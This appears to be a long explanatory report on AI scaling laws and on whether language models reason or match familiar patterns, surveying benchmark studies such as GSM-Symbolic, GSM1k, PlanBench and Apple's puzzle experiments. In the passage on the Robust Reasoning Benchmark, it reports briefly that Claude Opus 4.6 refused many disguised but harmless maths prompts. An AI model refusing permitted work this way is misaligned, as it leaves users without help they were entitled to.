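The main practical lesson still holds, which is that for a fixed amount of computation, developers should increase parameters and text together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing budget and scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. A modest difference in loss can therefore accompany a noticeable difference in ability.

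Other researchers have since reproduced the Chinchilla result, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original experiments well, but that its predictions of larger models' loss become less accurate the further those models are from the ones used to fit it. Forecasts about future systems depend on this kind of extrapolation.

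### From loss to ability

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, but it doesn't indicate which tasks the model will be able to do. OpenAI accurately forecast a measure of GPT-4's overall performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of its resources, as Bowman notes, but nobody could make similar forecasts for particular skills. Bowman compares training a larger model to "buying a mystery box". On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 tasks, larger models did better on average, but their performance on individual tasks could improve gradually, improve suddenly, stay level or get worse.

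If skills can appear suddenly, a failure in today's model is weak evidence that a model ten times larger will fail too. But no scaling law guarantees that any particular failure will go away. The optimists had the better record at the time. In a 2021 forecasting competition with cash prizes, entrants predicted how well language models would do on two difficult tests over the next four years. Results in 2022 already exceeded their forecasts for 2024.

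### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a forecast on these trends in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher, which is roughly what he means by AGI.

He counts orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in what he calls effective compute. This grows through more computing power and through algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that reach the same result with less computation. A method that halves the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

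| Growth in | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3,000–10,000 times | 100–1,000 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10–100 times | 10–1,000 times |
| Effective compute | about 30,000–1,000,000 times | 1,000–1,000,000 times |

Aschenbrenner estimated that the contributions from computing power and algorithms were each growing about threefold a year. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites similar figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, with computing power growing fourfold a year and algorithms threefold. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would increase 100,000-fold by 2027. Since his best guess for algorithms was a 100-fold gain, this requires a 1,000-fold increase in computing power, which he considered plausible but less certain than a 100-fold increase.

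The third part of his argument, "unhobbling", bears most directly on the failures of 2024. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4 already had most of the raw ability it needed, but that developers were getting too little out of it. A person would also do badly on a hard mathematics problem if they had to give the first answer that came to mind, and he estimated that letting a model write out its steps could help with mathematics as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. He also cited tests by METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. The pretrained GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better post-training and tools nearly 40%.

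He wrote that models still had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer and couldn't work on a project for days. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens, or about a few minutes of human thought, whereas months of thought would take millions. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors and make plans.

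Aschenbrenner also took the shortage of text seriously and granted that there was "a very real chance things stall out", but he thought models could learn much more from the text they had. During training, a model in effect skims a mathematics textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, tries the exercises, gets some wrong and tries again. He expected developers to find ways to train models to study more like students.

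The case for unhobbling is strong because METR's results all come from the same pretrained model, so extra pretraining can't explain the improvement. The argument that more effective compute leads to more general ability is much weaker. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and expects another jump of the same size, but scaling laws don't measure ability in school years. Any remaining failure could also be explained as a hobble that nobody has removed yet, but he named several hobbles in advance, so that part of his forecast can be checked.

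### What Amodei and Altman said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued mainly from past experience. He said in November 2024, according to TIME, that people had objected at every stage of scaling, most recently that data would run out or that models couldn't reason. He had seen such objections often enough to think that scaling would probably continue. In an earlier podcast interview, which Aschenbrenner quotes, he guessed that a shortage of data "will not be a blocker" because there were many ways around it.

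In a Bloomberg passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Amodei calls scaling laws "empirical regularities" and says he would bet on them continuing but isn't certain. Marcus, who disagrees with Amodei about how long they will last, likewise calls them mere observations in Fortune (2025). He compares them to Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that held for decades before it arguably slowed.

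Sam Altman partly credited OpenAI's success to a "religious level of belief" in scaling, according to TIME. When Marcus claimed in November 2024 that his predictions of diminishing returns had come true, Altman replied that "there is no wall". Amodei said that if Anthropic couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Neither executive offered evidence that outsiders could examine, and both needed investors to believe in further progress.

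### The dispute over a slowdown

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had challenged this optimism in June 2024. In *AI scaling myths*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that scaling laws describe only how well models predict text. Users care about new abilities, and no such law exists for those. If models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, adding more data will stop helping once the data covers every task it ever will.

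They also argued that trends end without warning. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines cared more about fuel, and processor makers stopped raising clock speeds in the 2000s because it had become expensive and mostly pointless. Models could likewise stop getting bigger. Cost was holding back many possible uses of AI, and companies were already releasing smaller, cheaper models that matched or outperformed their largest ones.

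Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Aschenbrenner didn't expect scaling alone to be enough either, and was also counting on unhobbling. They disagreed about how much other methods would add. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that learning from self-generated attempts, as AlphaZero had done in board games, might work for programming, but that few other fields would allow it.

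In November 2024 the press reported that the largest new models were disappointing. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the reports. Bloomberg's story, which NDTV carried, described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weakness at programming partly on a lack of code to train on. In the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

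These reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, and Sutskever stood to benefit if scale mattered less because, as TIME pointed out, his new company had less money and computing power than its rivals. OpenAI did release Orion, as GPT-4.5, in February 2025.

Diminishing returns are consistent with the scaling law, under which each equal improvement takes more computation than the last. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, training a model like Chinchilla with ten times the computation, split evenly between parameters and text, lowers the loss by about 0.07. Another tenfold increase lowers it by only about 0.05. An Anthropic spokesperson could therefore truthfully tell TIME that the company had seen no "deviations from scaling laws" while people in the industry complained that each new model improved less.

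The new models may also have been a smaller step than people assumed. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that repeating the jump would require up to a million specialised chips, more than any existing cluster had. He had also talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought their expectations had been extremely high.

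### The turn to reasoning models

Optimists replied that progress was now coming from methods other than making models larger. The Decoder reported that Altman planned to focus on o1 and its successors. In December remarks quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark conceded that larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks. But he thought that scaling had continued, and perhaps accelerated, if one included the computation a model uses while answering. *Scaling realities*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, likewise found no reason for pessimism, because post-training was still adding specific abilities very quickly.

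How much extra thinking helps depends on the task. Hu and Tong reported that Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told an audience that 20 seconds of thought in a poker game had helped a program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But Aschenbrenner cites a study of the board game Hex in which using about 16 times more computation during play had the same effect as using about ten times more in training. Neither result shows how much training extra thinking could replace in a language model.

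Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), thought it was too early to declare model scaling dead. Companies might have held back their larger models because of technical trouble, or because they were still trying to improve them. On the evidence then available, o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, somewhat better at biology, and hardly better at English. One would expect this pattern if longer reasoning helps a model use knowledge it already has but can't supply what is missing. A model that has never encountered a language's idioms can't work them out by reasoning longer.

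They were also cautious about letting a model retry until a checking program accepts an answer. If the checker occasionally approves wrong answers, more attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted. Narayanan and colleagues found that in many realistic programming settings, results stopped improving after about ten attempts and then got worse.

### What each side could claim by late 2026

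By late 2026 models had overcome many of the failures that critics listed in 2024, partly in the ways Aschenbrenner had suggested. They reasoned at length, used tools and completed longer tasks. His remark about reinforcement learning came three months before o1-preview, and DeepSeek's model later learned to check its own work through reinforcement learning. Both sides could cite this success. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that more web text and larger models had not achieved it alone, and critics of next-token prediction could add that training on checked answers was a change of method.

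For competition mathematics, there is good evidence that the gains came from outside pretraining. The best evidence comes from experiments that hold the pretrained model fixed, such as DeepSeek's, which produced a large gain on the AIME without more web text. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 probably has a similar explanation, since *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* describes o1 as based on GPT-4o, but OpenAI has published too little about the training to be sure.

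The evidence is much thinner for the leading systems as a whole. A new model usually differs from the previous one in its pretraining, its post-training and the amount of reasoning it does, and companies don't publish versions in which only one of these has changed. The stages are also hard to separate because reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining. Even a gain from pretraining may not come from more web text. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in June 2024 that researchers were already concentrating on cleaner data instead of larger collections.

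## Whether models reason or match familiar patterns

A model that solves a mathematics problem may have used a general method, or it may have recalled the solution to a similar problem and filled in the new details. When the problem is familiar, it is hard to tell which from the answer alone. To find out, several groups in 2024 took problems that models could often solve and changed details that shouldn't matter, such as names, numbers or word order. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that relies on resemblance to familiar problems should do worse. This is an experimental test of Marcus's argument about out-of-distribution problems.

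### School problems as templates

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in October 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations, and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 variants from each template, which gave them 50 sets of 100 problems. They then tested 21 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models. Each prompt began with eight solved problems and told the model to think step by step.

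Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original wording than they typically did on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, since GSM8K is popular and its test problems may have ended up in training data. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. GPT-4o's drop from the original wording to the variants was negligible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

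| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The "two more clauses" column shows results on longer versions of the problems. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $6 + $25 = $31. The longer version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, so an hour costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. The smaller models did far worse on such problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of pattern matching, but anyone who makes occasional mistakes will make more of them when there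 are more steps. The accuracy of o1-preview hardly changed, which is more informative.

Based on all its results, "GSM-Symbolic" hypothesises that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

### Whether the drop was real

Phi-3-mini's drop from 85.0% to 80.7% looks convincing because the lower score is based on 5,000 variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 85% as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from it. Those scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so their average is accurate to about 0.4 points, and a gap of 4.3 points seems far too large to be due to chance.

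But the 85% comes from a single test of 100 problems. Scores also varied among the sets of variants, and if they follow a bell curve, about one set in fourteen would score at least 4.3 points above the average. The original set could have been one of those by chance.

The 5,000 variants, 50 for each of 100 problems, also carry much less information than 5,000 different problems would. If a model makes a mistake about how the phone company charges for calls, it will probably repeat it in many of that problem's 50 variants.

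Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised an objection of this kind in 2025. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They defend their own assumptions by arguing that someone who truly understood a question would answer every renamed version of it the same way, so chance would hardly affect the results. Their argument reasonably describes an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't help establish how much a real model's accuracy has fallen.

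Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a variant

They estimated the second term 2,000 times, each time from 100 templates drawn at random with replacement, keeping all versions of a template together. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. This count is generous because it isn't corrected for testing 20 models. If there were no effect, about one in 20 would still pass the usual threshold by chance.

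Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Apple's team had written that the range did not increase significantly. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The larger numbers may also help to explain why 21 of 25 models scored higher on the originals. Such agreement would be very unlikely by chance if the models had taken separate tests, but they all took the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than the variants, most models would score higher on them regardless of what they had memorised.

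Apple's team had argued that arithmetic could not explain much of the drop, because models rarely miscalculate with numbers of this size. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the equations in its answers right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%. This 2.3-point difference compares with a drop of nearly 8 points in the model's accuracy, so miscalculation probably explains some of the drop but not most of it.

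Larger numbers may also lead models to make more logical errors. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic ones. With the mildest change, logical errors rose by 6 percentage points for the small Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for two other small models.

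To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues reworded the eight solved examples in the prompt, or had the model write a short program for a computer to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant in any of the four new formats. Phi-2 still showed the effect with reworded text but not with programs, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, they found no better explanation than the repetition of learned patterns.

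Their paper did not test the irrelevant clauses or OpenAI's models, and every model in it had fewer than 30 billion parameters. It undermines the general claim that changing names and numbers reveals a lack of reasoning, but it does not address the largest drops in Apple's results.

### Irrelevant clauses

Those drops came from adding a statement that sounds relevant but changes nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

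44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B correctly calculated the 88 kiwis for Sunday, then subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gives the current prices of school supplies a customer buys and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill comes to $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, with Phi-3-mini the worst affected. GPT-4o lost about 32 points compared with the ordinary variants, and o1-preview about 15. Luck or slightly larger numbers cannot easily explain drops this large. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved variants of the same problem first, which should have shown which information mattered. Some models improved considerably, but others did about as badly as before.

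School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a solver may assume that every number has to be used. A pupil who has done hundreds of them might subtract the kiwis too. Some of Apple's clauses are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think that the donated items should be left out. The kiwi problem is clearly worded, and the models still followed the school convention over the plain meaning of the sentence, as one would expect if they were matching patterns.

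*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) gives indirect evidence about newer models. It disguised the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One version alternated the words of two problems, and the model had to solve only the first, so half of the text was irrelevant. Others inserted "not not" before adjectives and numbers, reversed the letters of each word or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt always explained how to undo the change.

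GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the changes well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised prompts, but refusals are weak evidence about its ability to solve them. The five open reasoning models did much worse. Their average accuracy across the changes fell by as much as 54%, and at least one failed completely on some changes. An answer counted as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, so some failures may have come from running out of tokens.

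The good results also call for caution because the AIME problems and their answers were public well before the test, so a model might recognise a problem from a fragment and remember the answer. It is also easier for a model to ignore half of a prompt when told which half than to ignore a misleading remark about small kiwis. Still, the leading models of 2026 are probably much less easily distracted than those of 2024, while many open models remain fragile.

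### New problems in an old style

Contamination is easier to study with problems that no model could have seen. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

They took more care than Apple's team to match the difficulty. They requested the same mix of shorter and longer problems and discarded some so that the answers in the two sets were similar in size. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

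Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on it. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K also tended to show larger drops (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

But the leading models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had inflated some models' scores, but even those models could solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

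Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a sufficiently strong model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test. By mid-2024, memorised test problems were a poor explanation for what the best models could do at this level. Later models may still have memorised other benchmarks, because any public test can leak into training data.

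### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Some of the same models had serious trouble with a much shorter problem. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice's M sisters and Alice herself.

The researchers used four pairs of small numbers and tested each pair at least 30 times with each of three kinds of instruction, one of which allowed the model to write only the answer. On average, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and several were never right.

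The accuracy of the better models also varied widely with the numbers in the problem, which the averages do not show. It could be close to 100% or close to zero. GPT-4o usually gave the correct answer, 2, when Alice had one sister and four brothers, but usually gave a wrong answer when she had four sisters and one brother. The most common mistake across models was to answer M, the number of Alice's sisters, without counting Alice herself. Taking a vote among a model's answers, which helped the chess models trained on weak players, would not help here because the most common answer is often wrong.

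Nezhurina and colleagues then asked different questions about the same family. Most models correctly answered how many siblings Alice had, how many brothers her sister had and how many girls there were in total. The last answer is also M + 1, so the models could add and could identify Alice as a girl, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

All the numbers were tiny, so arithmetic can't explain the swings, though it may explain part of Apple's results. The four versions also differed in whether they mentioned the brothers or the sisters first, but the order makes no difference to the answer. Changing the numbers or the order should not have affected a model that had worked out the family relations.

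Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a few weeks after the problem became public and answered three of the four versions correctly every time. It did much worse on a closely related problem about Alice and her brother Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. To test whether training on the original problem could produce this pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original. The model became nearly perfect on those versions but still did poorly on the Alice and Bob problem. This makes contamination a plausible explanation for Claude's result, though Anthropic's training data is not public.

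OpenAI's o1-preview was clearly better, solving the original problem almost every time. It did equally well on a harder problem about cousins that requires working out both sides of the family and ignoring some relatives. It was less consistent on a problem about two circles of colleagues who share one member, where its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 80% depending on a single number in the problem. The smaller o1-mini almost always failed the cousins problem, even though OpenAI had reported that it beat o1-preview on the AIME, a math competition.

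In June 2025, *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open reasoning models, repeated the test with a version about male and female friends. Open models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models did better on average than much larger conventional ones, including Llama 3.1 405B. Yet OpenThinker-32B still scored nearly 100% on two versions and nearly zero on another. The results of o1-preview and o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of early 2025, varied much less. The failure had therefore shrunk considerably in OpenAI's reasoning models, but copying their style of reasoning did not remove it from smaller models.

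### Common tasks and rare ones

If models depend on what is common in web text, they should do better when the task or the answer is common, even if the procedure is the same. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*, partly by asking models to decode the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". People on the internet have long used this shift to hide spoilers and the answers to jokes. GPT-4 did far better with it than with a shift of two, which is rare.

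The probability of the answer also mattered. GPT-4 decoded the hidden message correctly 51% of the time when it was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. A solver following the cipher's rule should do equally well on both, because a cipher has only one correct solution, however odd it sounds. Language models favour probable text, which made GPT-4 less accurate when the correct answer was improbable.

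The same researchers tested o1-preview in October 2024. Reinforcement learning had weakened the influence of probability on its performance, and it was much better at rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones.

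Golikov and colleagues disguised contest problems by rearranging their text in unusual ways. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could undo the rearrangements before solving the problems, which suggests that the effect of rare tasks has shrunk further in these models. The result doesn't settle whether improbable answers still cause trouble, because a contest problem is ordinary text once decoded.

### Counting letters

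In the summer of 2024, chatbots became notorious for claiming that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. This mistake is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the model doesn't receive the word as letters. The tokenizer may split it into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the number that represents "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. A model has to learn the spelling of its tokens indirectly, from text in which people spell words out or discuss them.

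Tokenization is probably only part of the explanation. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Fu, Ferrando and colleagues found that models could often identify the letters in a word but miscounted those that occurred more than once. Counting letters was therefore a separate difficulty from identifying them.

A model can get round both problems by writing the word one letter at a time, which usually puts each letter in a separate token, and keeping a running count. Reasoning models can do this without being told to. Leading models now rarely make the error on ordinary words, though they still have no direct access to the letters within a token. Golikov and colleagues still list tokenization breakdowns among the ways open reasoning models fail on rearranged text.

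### Facts that work in one direction

Some failures appear only when a model has to draw a conclusion from what it learned in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then complete a statement that began with the composer's name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one.

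A similar gap appeared for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

This failure comes from both the training method and the text. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to predict her name from his, but gives it little direct training in predicting his name from hers. Well-known facts appear on the web in both orders, so the failure shows mainly in facts that people nearly always state in one order.

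Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so this failure is not a general inability to reason backwards. A model may therefore draw the correct conclusion from a document in its prompt, yet fail to draw the same conclusion after being trained on that document.

In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and fine-tuning* that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still generalized poorly to reversed facts after further training, but did much better with the same information in its prompt. They narrowed the gap by having a model write out what followed from the facts and adding this to the training text. Retrieval, or looking documents up, also avoids the problem by putting the fact in the prompt, but neither remedy changes what a model learns from a sentence it has seen in only one direction.

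### Which documents a model relies on

All of these tests infer what a model is doing from its answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by asking which pretraining documents had made a model more likely to give a particular answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate from the model's parameters how the probability of an answer would change if a document had slightly more weight in training.

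They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Some of their questions were factual, and others needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line. For a line through (2, 3) and (6, 11), the slope is (11 − 3) ÷ (6 − 2) = 2.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Different facts also depended on largely different documents. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among the most influential documents. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, and many explained the procedure in words, formulas or computer code. The models also relied less heavily on any single document than they did for the factual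 questions.

This is good evidence that the models did not simply look up answers to these problems. They had learned something more general from worked examples and could apply it to numbers that did not appear alongside the answer in the influential documents. But the finding fits Chollet's account of a memory full of small programs just as well as it fits a more flexible kind of reasoning, because in both cases the model has learned a procedure for slopes and fills in new values.

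The two models were also much smaller than GPT-4o and had no reasoning training like o1's. Influence functions give only approximate results. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the leading commercial models because it requires both the parameters and the training text. But they can test those models on problems that probably have no ready-made procedure on the web, as Chollet tried to do with ARC.

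## Whether longer reasoning solves planning and unfamiliar puzzles

A reasoning model can try an approach, notice that it fails and try another before it answers. This should help with planning if, as Kambhampati argued, standard models failed because they retrieved plausible steps without checking how they fit together. Planning problems are a good test of this because a simple program can check whether a plan works.

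### Stacking blocks under other names

Kambhampati's group created PlanBench, a set of planning problems, in 2022. In its best-known part, the solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of three to five blocks into another. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. This part has 600 problems, and their shortest solutions take 2 to 16 steps.

A second version disguises the same problems by changing the words. "Pick up" might become "attack", and a block with nothing on it might be described as an object that has "province". The prompt still explains what each action requires and what it changes, so the logic is identical. As with Apple's reworded school problems, the new wording should affect only a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks.

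*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared o1-preview, released a week earlier, with the standard models of the time. The table gives the share of problems each model solved when the prompt contained no worked example.

| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
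| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The standard models evidently depended on the familiar wording. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the researchers gave it a key for translating the disguised terms back into ordinary ones. Language models are good at translation, so the key should have closed most of the gap.

The disguise made o1-preview much less accurate too, but it still solved more than half the problems. Because the model might have seen the published disguise in training, the researchers made a new one from random strings. With the new disguise, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems. It may have done worse because it had seen the published disguise before, or because random strings are hard to keep track of. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up, found the same pattern in Logistics, a second kind of problem.

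o1-preview still did poorly on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary block problems that needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. When Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 of the short problems so that no plan could reach the goal, o1-preview correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote complete but impossible plans for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

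Longer reasoning seems to help with disguised problems partly by giving a model room to adapt to the new names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Its successful solutions to disguised block problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning, far more than its solutions to the ordinary versions.

### Planning since 2024

Newer models have largely overcome this failure. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which now includes models from 2026, provides the best evidence. It tested models on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest block problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not run any software, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised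 versions, random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, a standard model, failed in the same way as the 2024 models. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better because OpenAI had trained it specifically to reason.

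Gemini's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised the puzzle behind the random strings in four of the eight domains, but never in the other four. It regularly identified Sokoban, for instance, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. If it relied on remembering these puzzles, the disguise should have reduced the number of problems it solved more in the domains it didn't recognise. But that number fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only retrieves plans for familiar problems.

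Conventional planners still have important advantages. They typically took seconds on a single processor core, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. In Rovers, one of the domains that Gemini did not recognise, the planners solved 28 to 34 of the 45 problems and Gemini solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, however long, but conventional planners are still far ahead when the task is to find the shortest plan.

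In at least some cases, models have nearly solved PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of problems, including the disguised blocks. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the paper's planning method, so even recent models vary a good deal.

### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025 another group at Apple tried to find the point at which reasoning models fail. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on four puzzles that the researchers could enlarge step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which Marcus also uses as an example.

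To move n discs to another peg, a player moves the n − 1 smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five discs, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the procedure stays the same.

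The researchers compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, testing each model 25 times at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the standard versions did as well or better while using fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

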